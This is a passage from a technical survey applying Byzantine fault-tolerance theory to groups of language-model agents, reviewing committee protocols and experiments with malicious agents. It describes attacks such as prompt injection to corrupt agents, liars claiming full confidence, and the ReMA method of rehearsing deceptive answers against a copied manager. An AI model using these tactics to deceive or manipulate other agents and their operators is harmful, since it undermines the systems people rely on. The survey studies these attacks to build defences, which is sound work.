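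Dufoulon and Pandurangan's protocol relies on a coin toss that is hard to spoil. Each of k agents sends +1 or −1, and the sign of the sum is the result. The last speaker could choose the outcome of the XOR toss, but here the honest coins usually sum to a value on the order of √k away from zero, so the attacker must take over on the order of √k agents to be sure of reversing the sign. With at most ½√k Byzantine agents, all honest agents see the same result with probability at least one in six.

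The protocol divides the agents into committees of size s by their ID numbers and gives each committee one toss. The attacker knows every committee in advance, but it must take over about ½√s agents to spoil a toss. Each agent serves on only one committee, so the attacker reaches its takeover limit before it can spoil every toss. Capturing a committee also achieves less than in the opening example, because the committee supplies a coin only for agents that are still undecided. The protocol settles the value that the coin has to match one round before the toss, so a rushing adversary can't see the coin and then choose that value.

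The new protocol takes fewer rounds than the old one only when f is below about n/log² n, which is roughly 5,000 Byzantine agents in a million. With 1,000 Byzantine agents in a million, the formulas give 14 rounds instead of 72.

Bar-Joseph and Ben-Or's attacker looks at the new coin flips in each round and crashes about √(n log n) agents to keep the outcome open, so with f crashes it can delay agreement for about f/√(n log n) rounds. Efron's attacker plans across the whole run, because an agent it has taken over stays under its control without using more of its budget. The proof starts with a fixed schedule that crashes at most one agent per round and leaves agreement unfinished after R rounds with some probability p. This probability may be tiny, but log(1/p) is at most about R log n. Efron then shows that an attacker can force any event of probability p by taking over about √(n log(1/p))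 agents on average. An attacker that can take over f agents can therefore delay agreement for about f²/(n log n) rounds. The proof is in a preprint from July 2026, and an AI model produced the first draft of its key lemma.

The attacker gains most of this power by choosing whom to attack. Kowalski and Mirek (2019), in *On the complexity of fault-tolerant consensus*, study an attacker that lists its f possible victims before the run but decides during the run when each one crashes. If the list covers half the agents, their protocol takes a constant expected number of rounds, however large the group is. The protocol picks a few leaders at random, and at least one is probably not on the list, so the attacker can't crash it. Kowalski and Mirek call this attacker "weakly adaptive", but it is closer to a static adversary because its possible victims are fixed in advance.

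### Deleting a message that has already left

Agreement requires many messages when the attacker can use after-the-fact removal. Abraham and colleagues prove that, against such an attacker, any protocol that broadcasts one sender's value and succeeds with probability at least ¾ + ε requires honest agents to send at least (εf)² messages on average.

The proof extends Dolev and Reischuk's argument for deterministic protocols. It compares two runs that most honest agents can't tell apart. As an example, suppose there are 100 agents with f = 20, and the sender's verdict is "safe".

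1. In the first run, the attacker controls ten agents and the sender is honest. The ten follow the protocol, except that they send each other nothing and each ignores the first ten messages from the other 90. The 90 honest agents must output "safe". Suppose they send the ten at most 100 messages in total. Then at least one of the ten, agent P, receives no more than ten.
2. In the second run, P is honest. The attacker controls the other nine, plus the agents that would write to P, of which there are at most ten. It blocks their messages to P and otherwise has everyone behave as in the first run. This takes at most 19 agents.

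In the second run, P receives no messages. The remaining honest agents receive exactly what they received in the first run, so they output "safe" again. If P outputs "unsafe" when it receives nothing, the honest agents disagree. If P outputs "safe" instead, the attacker can cause disagreement by using the same method when the sender's verdict is "unsafe". To prevent both attacks, the honest agents have to send the ten more than (f/2)² = 100 messages.

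A static adversary can carry out this attack on a deterministic protocol, because it can calculate who will write to P. In a randomised protocol, agents may choose their recipients at random, so the attacker learns who is writing to P only when a message leaves. It must then take over the sender and delete the message before it arrives. Abraham and colleagues' attacker picks P at random and does this for the first f/2 messages addressed to P. Signatures don't prevent the attack, because the attacker never forges anything.

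For a panel of agents, the minimum number of messages is small. A protocol that never fails has ε = ¼, so with f = 20 Byzantine agents the bound is only 25 messages, while 100 agents that each write once to all the others send 9,900. With 200,000 Byzantine agents, the bound is 2.5 billion.

In an asynchronous network, an attacker can get the same effect by delaying messages. *Validated Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement with Optimal Resilience and Asymptotically Optimal Time* (Abraham, Malkhi and Spiegelman, 2018) requires a protocol to finish once all messages from honest parties have arrived, and counts a party as honest only if the attacker never takes it over. The attacker can therefore take over a sender and hold back its earlier messages forever, so the quadratic bound applies here too. The paper leaves open whether the bound would still apply if messages sent before a takeover had to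 arrive.

### Attackers that are slower to act

If the attacker can't retract messages already sent, its power depends on how quickly it can take over an agent. Abraham calls an adversary "delayed adaptive" if each takeover takes effect only after a set number of rounds. If a committee finishes its work within that time, the attacker gains nothing by seeing which agents were drawn for it. The software can then use a new committee for each decision.

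But each new committee gives the attacker another chance to gain a majority with the agents it already controls. If 20 of 100 agents are malicious, they hold a majority in 5.3% of random committees of five, so over 20 independent draws the chance that the attacker controls at least one committee is 66%. With committees of 15, the chance over 20 draws is 3.5%.

Abraham's "weakly adaptive" adversary can take over an agent only after that agent has sent all its messages for the round. The adversary therefore can't change a vote that a committee member is about to send. If a different committee handles the next step, the takeover comes too late to be useful.

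*Not a COINcidence* (Cohen, Keidar and Spiegelman, 2020) instead limits how soon the attacker can use information. The attacker can take over agents immediately, but it can use an honest message's content to schedule another message's delivery only if the second message causally depends on the first. Under this limit, random committees of about log n members, in which each member sends one message, reach agreement even in an asynchronous network. The protocol tolerates nearly n/4.5 Byzantine agents, and the total number of words sent grows in proportion to n instead of n², up to logarithmic factors.

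### Secret committees and speaking once

A new committee gives little protection if the attacker knows its members before they send their messages. The blockchain design in Chen and Micali's *Algorand* (2016) keeps the members secret. As in Micali's method for choosing a leader, each participant uses its secret key to compute a number for the round, with a proof that others can check. A participant whose number falls below a threshold is on the committee, and nobody else knows it is a member until it sends its message and proof.

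Once a member votes, the attacker knows who it is. The attacker can then take over that member and make it vote the other way in the same round. *Byzantine Agreement with Less Communication* (2021) points out that an attacker that controls message delivery can even make the second vote arrive before the first.

Algorand prevents this by giving members a separate key for each step and having them destroy it after use. An attacker who later takes over a member has no key for signing a second vote. *Another Look at ALGORAND* (2019) objects that users have no incentive to destroy their old keys and could sell them to the attacker.

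Abraham, Chan and colleagues avoid relying on deletion by drawing a separate committee for each possible vote. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 5% chance of being eligible to vote "safe" and a separate 5% chance for "unsafe". If an attacker takes over an agent that has just voted "safe", that agent has only a 5% chance of being eligible to vote "unsafe", the same as any other agent.

This works for yes-or-no votes, but *A Lower Bound for Byzantine Agreement and Consensus for Adaptive Adversaries* (2020) describes a weakness called vote grinding. If there are many possible values, an attacker can try them until one makes its agents eligible. Free text would make this very easy. If eligibility depended on the whole message, an attacker with a 5% chance per message would need about 20 rewordings on average. If it depended only on the verdict, the attacker could take over a member and send the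 same verdict with different reasons.

In another approach, by King and Saia, the winners of an election are lists of random numbers instead of agents. Agents hold each list only as secret shares. As a list advances to later stages, they divide its shares again among more agents and erase the old shares, so an attacker has to take over more agents to learn or destroy an important list.

Gentry, Halevi and colleagues, in *YOSO* ("you only speak once"), generalise the idea of a member that stops mattering once it has spoken. A protocol assigns work to roles, each of which sends a single message and then has no further part in the computation, so an attacker gains nothing by taking over the machine behind a finished role. *Constant-Round YOSO MPC Without Setup* explains that the recipients must stay hidden too, because an attacker that sees who receives a message learns whom to target next.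 This secrecy adds overhead, and Abraham, Chouatt and colleagues (2025), in *Nested YOSO MPC*, list heavy use of broadcast among the limitations of existing ways to assign roles.

Having each committee member speak only once doesn't help if the attacker can take over a member as it speaks and change or erase its work. *Secret Quorums* (2024) deals with this attacker by hiding the members' identities until the committee has finished validating, rather than only until each member sends its first message.

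### Taking over a named language-model agent

Which of these models fits language-model agents depends on how quickly an attacker can take over an agent it has just chosen, and whether it can take back messages that agent has already sent. There don't seem to be published measurements of either, but how these systems work gives some guidance.

Prompt injection resembles weakly adaptive corruption. An agent that reads its messages at the start of each round can obey a planted instruction only after reading it, and by then it has sent its messages for the previous round. The attacker also needs a way to reach that particular agent, such as a web page it will open or a colleague the attacker already controls. (If the instruction spreads from agent to agent by itself, the attacker may not be choosing the victims at all.)

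The proofs assume that every takeover succeeds, but an injection may fail. Suppose each attempt works one time in five, independently, and the attacker gets one attempt at each member of the committee of five. It then captures a majority in 5.8% of runs, close to the static adversary's 5.3%. But independence is doubtful if the members are five copies of one model. If the same text works on all five members or on none, the attacker captures the whole committee in 20% of runs.

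Breaking into the computer that runs an agent may take longer than the whole task, in which case a static or delayed model fits better. An attacker that already controls a server shared by all the agents can take over any of them immediately, so a limit of 20 compromised agents out of 100 would be meaningless.

Whether an attacker can recall a message depends on where it is stored before the recipients read it. If agents post to a shared document or a chat that lets authors delete their posts, an attacker who takes over an author can delete any of that author's posts that the others haven't read yet, which gives it after-the-fact removal. Deleting a post doesn't remove it from the context of an agent that has already read it. A log that agents can add to but not edit prevents such deletions by an attacker that controls only agents, but someone who controls the log itself can still delete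 entries.

A trusted manager can provide some of the cryptographic defences with much less overhead. It can draw the committee privately, keep the members' names out of every other agent's prompt, accept one message from each member, and release nothing until all five verdicts are in. If the agents belong to different owners who have no manager they all trust, they need the cryptography, and owners could again keep and sell their old keys.

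## Experiments with a fixed set of malicious agents

The simplest way to test a group of language models against hostile members is to choose those members before the run and leave them in place. Such adversaries are static, but they can differ in how capable and well informed they are. In the experiments in this section, the agents labeled malicious range from attackers that read the whole discussion to agents that are trying their best to do the task well.

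### Weak models, scripts and hostile prompts

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim, that groups of language models can cope with six malicious members out of seven. The normal agents run GPT-4o-mini, and the malicious agents run GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model. The prompts in the appendix tell the agents that they are helpful assistants, and none asks the weaker model to deceive anyone. The "attack strategies" listed there specify only where the weaker agents are placed in the network. By the definitions used in this report, the "malicious" agents are honest agents that make mistakes.

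Other researchers script their malicious agents. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, hostile agents skip the normal procedure and send a stored answer to an unrelated question. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, a system in which "workers" answer a question and "evaluators" score the answers. In the experiments, malicious workers give answers with inserted advertisements and altered numbers, and malicious evaluators give full marks to malicious workers and zero to everyone else. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), language models play a game of trust with a scripted player that always promises to cooperate and never does.

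Some experiments give an agent a hostile prompt and let the model choose its tactics. *Can AI Agents Agree?* does this, as does *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that gives hostile instructions to one or more members of a team of specialist agents.

All these attackers control agents, not channels, so the last column of the table gives what the agents do.

| Study | Group and task | Who is malicious | When: what they read before writing | What they do |
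|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 7 agents; school maths, common sense, harmless questions that sound dangerous | 1 to 6 agents running a weaker model | Neighbours' earlier answers | Answer as well as they can |
| Lee and colleagues | 7 or 9 agents; maths and common sense | 1 to 3 scripted agents | Nothing | Send an irrelevant answer and claim full confidence |
| Jo and Park | Up to 10 workers, 8 honest evaluators; exam questions | Scripted workers and up to 7 scripted evaluators | Evaluators know which answers are malicious, but not the other scores | Spoil answers; give scores of 100 or 0 |
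| *Can AI Agents Agree?* | 8 honest agents; settle on one number | 1 to 4 agents with a hostile prompt | Earlier rounds before proposing, current proposals before voting | Send any number and argument, the same to everyone |
| El Mir and colleagues | Usually 4 agents; a game of trust | 1 or 2 scripted agents | Nothing | Promise to cooperate, then don't |
| Kavathekar and colleagues | 4 specialists; tasks in law, finance, news, health and education | One or more agents with a hostile prompt | Earlier turns, depending on the layout | Sabotage, collude or contradict each other |

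The scripted agents of Lee and El Mir behave the same whatever the other agents write, but the prompted ones read the others' messages. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* every agent, honest or not, sees the round's proposals before it votes on whether to stop, so the attacker has no timing advantage. In *TAMAS* it may have one by accident. One of the layouts has agents speak in a fixed order and another has them share a single message history, so a malicious agent with a late turn can read the other agents' work first. The main results give success rates by model and layout, not by speaking position, so they don't show how much a late turn helped.

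### Six malicious agents out of seven

The six "malicious" agents that Zheng and colleagues tested gave correct first answers more than half the time. These six and one strong agent each answered ten questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, giving 70 first answers. Between 63% and 71% of these were correct, depending on the layout. At 63%, 44 answers were correct, and the strong agent can account for at most ten of them, so the malicious agents got at least 34 of their 60 answers right. On average, more than four of the seven agents were right before they communicated, and the group's final answer was right on seven to nine of the ten questions.

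The second task is harder for the weaker model. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to beat one's wife at checkers, and an agent fails by refusing to answer. Only 23% to 34% of first answers were correct, or about two agents in seven. The group still got eight questions out of ten right when every agent could talk to every other, and nine when the strong agent was at the centre of a star network. It got only one right with a weak agent at the centre, and two when the agents were arranged in a chain. The good results suggest that a strong model can persuade weaker ones to correct a mistake, but a hostile agent would not be open to persuasion.

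The perfect scores come from a different method, confidence-weighted voting. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence. In one version, the agents state their own confidence. In the other, a small classifier trained on answers marked right or wrong reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether its answer is correct. With this classifier, the group chose the correct answer on all ten questions in every layout, even though the group's initial accuracy was exactly one in seven.

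An attacker that runs its own agent also controls the classifier's reading and can report any number. The weaker agents in the experiment could not do this. When every agent could communicate with every other, all seven ended with the right answer, including the six labelled Byzantine.

Lee and colleagues tested the stated-confidence approach against the obvious attack, an agent that sends rubbish and claims a confidence of 1.0. They used four strong agents, two weak ones and one liar, so the share of liars was well below one third. On 100 maths problems with all agents connected to each other, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 81% to 50%. On the 2025 problems from AIME, a harder maths contest, the majority of honest agents ended with the wrong answer to every problem in every layout tested.

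### Filtering by neighbourhood

Lee and colleagues propose a protocol called Self-Anchored Consensus, in which agents ignore each other's self-reported reliability. It builds on the F-local model, which limits each non-malicious agent to at most F malicious neighbours instead of limiting the total number of malicious agents.

When all the agents are connected to one another directly, this is the same as a limit of F in total. In a sparser network, the total can be larger. Suppose nine agents form a ring, each communicating only with its two neighbours, and every third agent is malicious. Each honest agent then has exactly one malicious neighbour, so the set is 1-local even though it contains a third of all the agents. In a longer ring with the same pattern, there are more malicious agents, but F is still 1. A local limit suits a large network in which an agent knows its neighbours but not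 the total number of agents.

In each round of the protocol, an agent does the following:

1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours and receives theirs.
2. It scores each answer from 0 to 1, including its own. The prompt tells it to solve the problem independently before judging.
3. It takes the answers that score below its own and discards up to F of them, starting with the lowest.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and either revises its own answer or keeps it.

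Suppose F is 3 and an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and its six neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Four of these are below 0.8, and the agent discards the lowest three. If it had scored its own answer 0.3, it would have discarded only the 0.1. The filter is therefore stricter for a confident agent than for a doubtful one, which is sensible as long as the confident agents are right.

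Lee and colleagues prove that, for a reliable agent, any answer that passes the filter scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. Suppose an answer from a malicious agent scores below the agent's own and passes. The agent must then have discarded F answers that score no higher than that one. At most F of its neighbours are malicious, and the answer from one of them was kept, so at least one discarded answer came from a reliable agent.

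The network must also stay connected when each agent ignores up to F neighbours, so Lee and colleagues require it to be (F + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with at least r neighbours outside that group. The ring fails for F = 1 because it can be split into two arcs in which no agent has two neighbours in the other arc. A network of seven fully connected agents is 4-robust, so F can be as high as 3. If the condition holds, at least one agent's information can always reach all the others after the filtering.

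Both results are guarantees about scores, which come from the same fallible model that wrote the answer. They do not guarantee that the agents will agree or be right. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent with a wrong answer may discard correct ones and stay wrong.

The protocol does much better than confidence-weighted voting against the liar. On the 100 maths problems with all agents connected, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 81% to 78% under the protocol and to 50% under confidence-weighted voting. The majority of honest agents was right on 78% of the problems under the protocol, compared with 49% under voting. With six rounds and seven agents, the protocol takes 91 calls to a language model, whereas asking each agent once takes seven.

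In the experiment with the most capable model, accuracy fell after the agents discussed their answers. Four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol faced three malicious agents on the problems of a 2025 maths tournament. All four honest agents had solved every problem before the discussion began, and since they were a majority of the seven, a plain vote on the first answers would have scored 100%. After the discussion, the honest majority was right on 93.3% of the problems with Self-Anchored Consensus and on 10% with confidence-weighted voting.

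### Scoring with a geometric median

In DecentLLMs, the workers answer in parallel without discussing or seeing one another's answers. Each evaluator then scores every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria. The software treats each evaluator's five scores for an answer as a point and combines these points using their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

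In Jo and Park's experiments, the workers are open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, and the evaluators are stronger models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3. On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times. Jo and Park report scores of 64 and 50 for systems that vote on one leader's proposal, but they didn't run those systems. They assumed the leader would propose an answer of a certain rank, low enough that the agents with worse answers could supply the votes to pass it.

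Jo and Park tested malicious evaluators on a single question, starting with eight honest evaluators and adding malicious ones one at a time. The system chose a correct answer with up to six malicious evaluators, but with seven it chose the malicious worker's answer. Seven out of 15 is still a minority, but it exceeds Jo and Park's formal limit of six.

An ordinary median would probably still have selected a correct answer with a seventh malicious evaluator. The honest evaluators gave the winning answer totals of between 66 and 100 points, and gave the malicious worker's answer at most 39. If seven malicious evaluators give the first answer 0 and the second 100, the median totals are 66 and 39. A geometric median over several criteria is easier to move because honest evaluators distribute their marks differently and so pull it in slightly different directions, while the malicious ones all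 pull it towards the same corner.

The example also favours the defence because an answer containing an advertisement is easy to mark down. Jo and Park note that the method might work less well if honest evaluators disagreed more and the malicious answer were good enough to earn some high marks.

### When there is no right answer

*Can AI Agents Agree?* uses a task with no single correct answer, so agents can't check an answer as they could with a maths problem. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group has up to 50 rounds to agree on any one of these starting numbers. The game ends when two thirds of all the agents vote to stop.

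Without attackers, ordinary software could agree on a number in one round, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest one. The language models agreed in 41.6% of 600 runs. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Larger groups did worse, with 46.6% success for four agents and 33.3% for sixteen. Mentioning that malicious agents might exist reduced Qwen3-14B's success from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were none.

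The researchers then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B, with 25 runs for each setting. Even one Byzantine agent in nine sharply reduced the success rate. Failed runs mostly ran out of time, and the attackers rarely got the group to settle on a bad value. With three or four attackers, all eight honest agents must vote to stop if the attackers refuse to, so one hesitant honest agent can keep the game going.

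The wording of the honest agents' prompt may have contributed to the stalling. Under one rule, all agents must propose the same value to win, but a later line applies this requirement only to the honest agents. An agent that takes the first rule literally will wait for every agent to agree, which a single attacker can prevent indefinitely. Repeating the experiments with one consistent rule would show how much of the stalling comes from the attack.

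Players in the *Byzantine Cheap Talk* game also have no answer to verify and must guess each other's intentions. Four players each announce one word and then choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare, those who hunted the stag get nothing. A player who hunts a hare always gets 3 points. El Mir and colleagues ran 20 trials of five rounds for each condition. The different line-ups together included models from six families.

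Without an attacker, all four players hunted the stag in 77% of rounds. With a scripted player that says "stag" and hunts a hare, this fell to 0%. That drop was unavoidable because success requires all four, so the other three players' choices are more informative. They chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second, after they had seen the betrayal, and 38% in the fifth. Mixtral and DeepSeek mostly switched to hares permanently and earned 2.42 points a round, while Qwen and Llama mostly kept hunting the stag and earned 0.45. In one trial, after four rounds of broken promises, Qwen reasoned that the repeated friendly words might show growing trust.

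A less predictable script does damage differently, by making the other agents wary. When the attacker hunted the stag half the time, the group could have succeeded in about half the rounds, but it succeeded in only 12%.

El Mir and colleagues also tested restricted layouts and argue that these multiply the harm an attacker does, but their own control casts doubt on this. In a star layout, where the outer players see only the central player's messages, the honest players chose the stag 28% of the time with an attacker in an outer position and 24% with no attacker. An attacker made a clear difference only at the centre, where the rate fell to 13%. The prompt for the restricted layouts also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and a question about whether it was safe to cooperate. When the researchers hid the same messages without telling the players, cooperation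 in the star was 88%. They attribute the low cooperation to the players' awareness of hidden information, but the leading question could have caused part of it.

### Teams without spare members

Voting depends on redundancy, which many teams of agents lack. A legal team in *TAMAS*, for example, has one agent each for research, case analysis, drafting and compliance. If the research agent invents a precedent, no second research agent can outvote it.

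Kavathekar and colleagues tested ten models in several layouts, with 50 cases for each kind of attack. In the three layouts from AutoGen, a framework for building agent teams, one Byzantine agent out of four reached its goal in 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the model and the layout. One in four is below the one-third bound, but that bound applies to groups whose members can stand in for one another.

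Colluding agents did worse, with success rates of 0% to 34%. The Byzantine agent only has to spoil the work, whereas the colluding agents have to complete a malicious task together, and the researchers often saw one of them succeed while the other failed. The lower rates therefore don't show that two attackers are weaker than one. The models almost never refused the hostile role, but they often played it badly. An attack success rate obtained with a hostile prompt thus depends on both the model's skill as an attacker and the team's resistance, and a better attacker could raise it without any change to the team.

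### Do language models beat the one-third bound?

Zheng and colleagues say that their agents often exceed the classical bound, and they credit the models' scepticism towards wrong messages. They base this on a comparison between conventional agents with two malicious members and language models with six. The six malicious members were mostly right about the maths, as their initial accuracy shows.

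Even with six real attackers, the result wouldn't contradict the theorem, because the bound applies when at least two honest agents have to agree with each other. If six of the seven agents are Byzantine, only one honest agent is left.

The experiments in which more than a third of the agents are hostile avoid the bound in other ways. The evaluators in Jo and Park's DecentLLMs tolerate six malicious members out of 14, or 43%. But DecentLLMs uses signed messages, a network with known maximum delays and a broadcast protocol that delivers the same message to everyone, and an honest majority is already known to be enough under those conditions.

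In the tournament experiment by Lee and colleagues, the honest agents withstood three liars out of seven without using signatures. They could do this because they were able to solve the problems themselves, which the classical bound doesn't assume. A lieutenant in the generals problem can't work out the commander's order without asking. An agent that can work out the answer alone can withstand any number of liars by ignoring all messages.

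No malicious agent in these experiments tells different agents different things, although the impossibility proof depends on that ability. *Can AI Agents Agree?* forbids it. Lee and colleagues and Jo and Park allow it in their threat models, but the attackers in their experiments don't do it. The scripted agents in the game of trust announce the same word to everyone.

A fair test would need only three agents, a commander and two lieutenants, and an order the lieutenants can't check. As in the original problem, a loyal lieutenant can receive the same two messages whether the commander or the other lieutenant is lying. The same input gives the model the same probabilities of answering "attack" or "retreat", however sceptical it is, so it can't respond correctly in both situations. It might do better if it could recognise a forged report by its style, but the style would then be serving as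 a rough signature.

There is no good evidence so far that language models exceed the bound. The bound does not apply when agents can check answers for themselves. In tasks where they can't, such as the number game, groups of language models fail with far fewer attackers than the bound allows.

### Do unpredictable agents fit the theory?

A more basic objection is that the classical theory doesn't describe language models at all. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that standard consensus protocols assume deterministic machines and make a majority decision permanent. A language model may give different answers to the same question, and may change its answer after the group has agreed. In their example, three agents first answer 17, 17 and 13, then answer 13, 17 and 13 after exchanging their reasoning, so the majority moves from the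 wrong answer to the right one.

Weaker models often change their answers after seeing those of other agents. When Llama 3.1-8B saw other agents' answers to 100 questions from a general knowledge exam, it changed 64 of its own, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 79%. DeepSeek-R1 changed only one. Ruan and colleagues build their protocol around such revisions, and assume that an agent shown several solutions can match the best of them. They also assume that agents may crash but otherwise follow the protocol. When some agents are malicious, a model's readiness to change its answers can hurt its accuracy as much as help it.

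A system can address the objection that models change their answers by treating each model's verdict as a fixed input and leaving the agreement to ordinary code. Even if the model behaves erratically while writing its verdict, the code then follows the protocol exactly. DecentLLMs treats its scores in a similar way. *Can AI Agents Agree?* instead has the models reach agreement themselves, and many of its runs got stuck at that step even without an attacker.

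Honest agents can still be wrong. Lee and colleagues count these agents as Byzantine too. This is valid because a protocol that tolerates F Byzantine agents tolerates any mixture of F malicious and mistaken ones. But mistaken agents quickly use up the F faults the protocol can tolerate, and the number of faults now changes from question to question.

If each of the five honest reviewers in the panel of seven with two malicious reviewers is wrong about one update in ten, independently of the others, at least one of them errs on 41% of updates. The guarantee lapses on those updates, because the one-third bound allows only two faults and the malicious reviewers already account for both. A majority vote counted by a trusted manager can tolerate one honest error as well as the two malicious votes, and it fails on at most 8% of updates. If the five honest reviewers are copies of one model that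 always err together, the guarantee lapses on only 10% of updates, but the majority vote also fails on those updates because all five honest votes are wrong.

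## Experiments that vary what the attacker can read

In the experiments described so far, the system's layout determined what the malicious agents could see. Wang and colleagues varied what the attacker could see and kept the rest of the attack the same. They built five systems, for tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. Each system has a manager and four groups of ten agents. For each task, two agents in one randomly chosen group are malicious. In this layout, a malicious agent normally can't see the honest answers.

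The researchers independently varied whether the attacker could read the honest answers, the aggregation rule, and the identity of the manager's language model. They ran 100 tasks per system for each combination.

### Rehearsing against a copy of the manager

The attack, called ReMA, never experiments on the real manager. The attacker builds its own copy and rehearses there:

1. A language model writes four candidate pairs of malicious answers, one answer for each malicious agent. Some openly tell the manager which answer to accept, and others hide a false claim in plausible reasoning.
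2. The copied manager combines each pair with the eight honest answers and produces a result.
3. A second model, the critic, scores each result and explains why the pair worked or failed. In an untargeted attack, a result scores higher the further it is from the correct answer. In a targeted attack, it scores higher the closer it is to a false answer that the attacker chose.
4. The two best pairs go back to the first model, which writes four variants of each.

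With 15 rounds, the attacker tries 4 + 14 × 8 = 116 pairs and sends the best one, which is the only pair the real manager sees.

When the attacker lacks a piece of information, it practises with a substitute. If it can't see the eight honest answers, it uses eight answers from its own agents, much as the attacker in *A Little Is Enough* estimated honest updates. If it doesn't know the rule, it practises against a different rule every three rounds. If it doesn't know the manager's model, it tests each pair on three models and prefers pairs that work on all of them.

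Wang and colleagues gave the attacker unusually good material for its guesses. Its stand-ins for the honest agents are drawn from the same six models and two software frameworks that the honest agents use, and the rules it practices with include the one the system actually uses. An attacker who knew less about the system would guess worse, so seeing the honest answers would probably help it more.

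### How much sight of the honest answers adds

The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks, averaged over the five systems. One rule is DecentLLMs, in which evaluators score each answer and the highest score wins. The other is a filtered summary, in which a detector discards answers that look like injected instructions and the manager's model summarises the rest.

| Aggregation rule | What else the attacker knows | Success without sight | Success with sight |
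|---|---|---|---|
| DecentLLMs | The manager's model | 51.4% | 52.0% |
| DecentLLMs | The rule and the manager's model | 87.4% | 91.8% |
| Filtered summary | Neither | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Filtered summary | The rule | 67.6% | 82.4% |

Seeing the honest answers made little difference against DecentLLMs. The gain of 4.4 percentage points in the second row is about 2.3 standard errors, so it may be real, but most of it comes from the education and finance tasks. Even an attacker that couldn't see the honest answers gained 36 points from knowing the rule.

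Against the filtered summary, seeing the honest answers added 14 or 15 points, far more than chance would explain. Knowing the rule added about 20. This may differ from the DecentLLMs result because DecentLLMs scores each answer separately, while a summarising model reads all the answers together. A malicious answer can then rebut a particular honest one, if the attacker knows what it says. But the comparisons also differ in whether the attacker knows the manager's model, so the rule may not be the only cause.

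The blind attacker has another advantage in the untargeted attack, because the critic needs the correct answer to score the results. The attacker therefore has less to learn from honest agents, which mostly give that answer. This doesn't seem to explain why reading the honest agents' responses helped so little against DecentLLMs. In the targeted attack, the critic uses only the false answer, yet reading the responses raised success only from 78.2% to 82.6% when the attacker knew the rule and the model.

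Rehearsal helped even when the attacker had to guess all three pieces of information. In that case, ReMA succeeded against DecentLLMs in about half the tasks. None of the earlier attacks tested, including AiTM and MAST, had a success rate above 15% on any of the five systems, even with all three pieces of information.

An attacker can also succeed by practising against a wrong guess at the rule. In another test, the attacker saw the honest answers and knew the manager's model, but practised against a single wrong rule. An attacker that practised on the filtered summary succeeded 92% of the time against a plain summary, compared with 77% for one that kept switching practice rules. The filtered and plain summaries are similar rules, so the practice carried over. Against DecentLLMs, success stayed between 49% and 56% whichever wrong rule the attacker practised on.

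If guessing works because honest agents' answers are predictable, it should be harder when the agents are more varied. Attacks did succeed less often as the number of different models in the system rose from two to eight. But Wang and colleagues tested this only with an attacker that could not read the other agents' answers. If the success rate of an attacker that could read them had fallen just as much, something other than harder guessing would have to explain the drop.

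The success rates don't account for the extra access and time an attacker needs to use the honest answers. A rushing attacker, which does use them, must break into the private channels, wait for all eight answers, and then rehearse 116 pairs while the manager waits. An attacker that guesses instead can start rehearsing as soon as the task arrives, so a short deadline would hurt the rushing attacker more.

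### Choosing the answer that others resemble

Wang and colleagues also propose a defence, SecMAS, that chooses the answer most similar to the others. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. SecMAS then compares every pair of answers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

Suppose a group has m agents, of which at most f are malicious. Each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the m − f − 2 other answers closest to it, and the answer with the highest score is selected. With ten agents and f = 2, each score is based on six other answers. For a malicious agent's answer, at most one of those six can also be malicious, so at least five come from honest agents.

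Suppose the honest answers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the two malicious answers are identical and have a similarity of 0.5 to the honest ones. An honest answer scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4, while a malicious answer scores 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5. To win, the malicious answers would need a similarity above 0.88 to the honest ones, so they could hardly reach a different conclusion.

The rule comes from Blanchard and colleagues' work on distributed training. A single extreme report can shift the overall average and so change which report is closest to it. The rule avoids this weakness because an extreme report is not close to any other.

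SecMAS has a proof behind it. If every honest answer has a similarity above 1 − ε to the correct answer, the chosen answer has a similarity to it above 1 − C²ε, where

C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2)/(m − 2f − 1)).

Wang and colleagues assume that honest answers cluster around the correct one with spread σ. The condition on the honest answers then holds with probability above 1 − m·exp(−ε²/2σ²). A second theorem uses the same C to limit how similar the chosen answer can be to a false answer the attacker prefers.

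For ten agents with f = 2, C² is about 10.2. If the honest answers all have a similarity above 0.99 to the correct one, the chosen answer's similarity is above 0.90. But if the honest answers are only above 0.90, the guaranteed minimum is slightly below zero, so the chosen answer could be unrelated to the correct one. Even without an attack, the final answers of these systems had an average similarity of just under 0.8 to the correct ones. If the answers to subtasks are no closer than that, the theorem guarantees nothing, and only the experiments support SecMAS.

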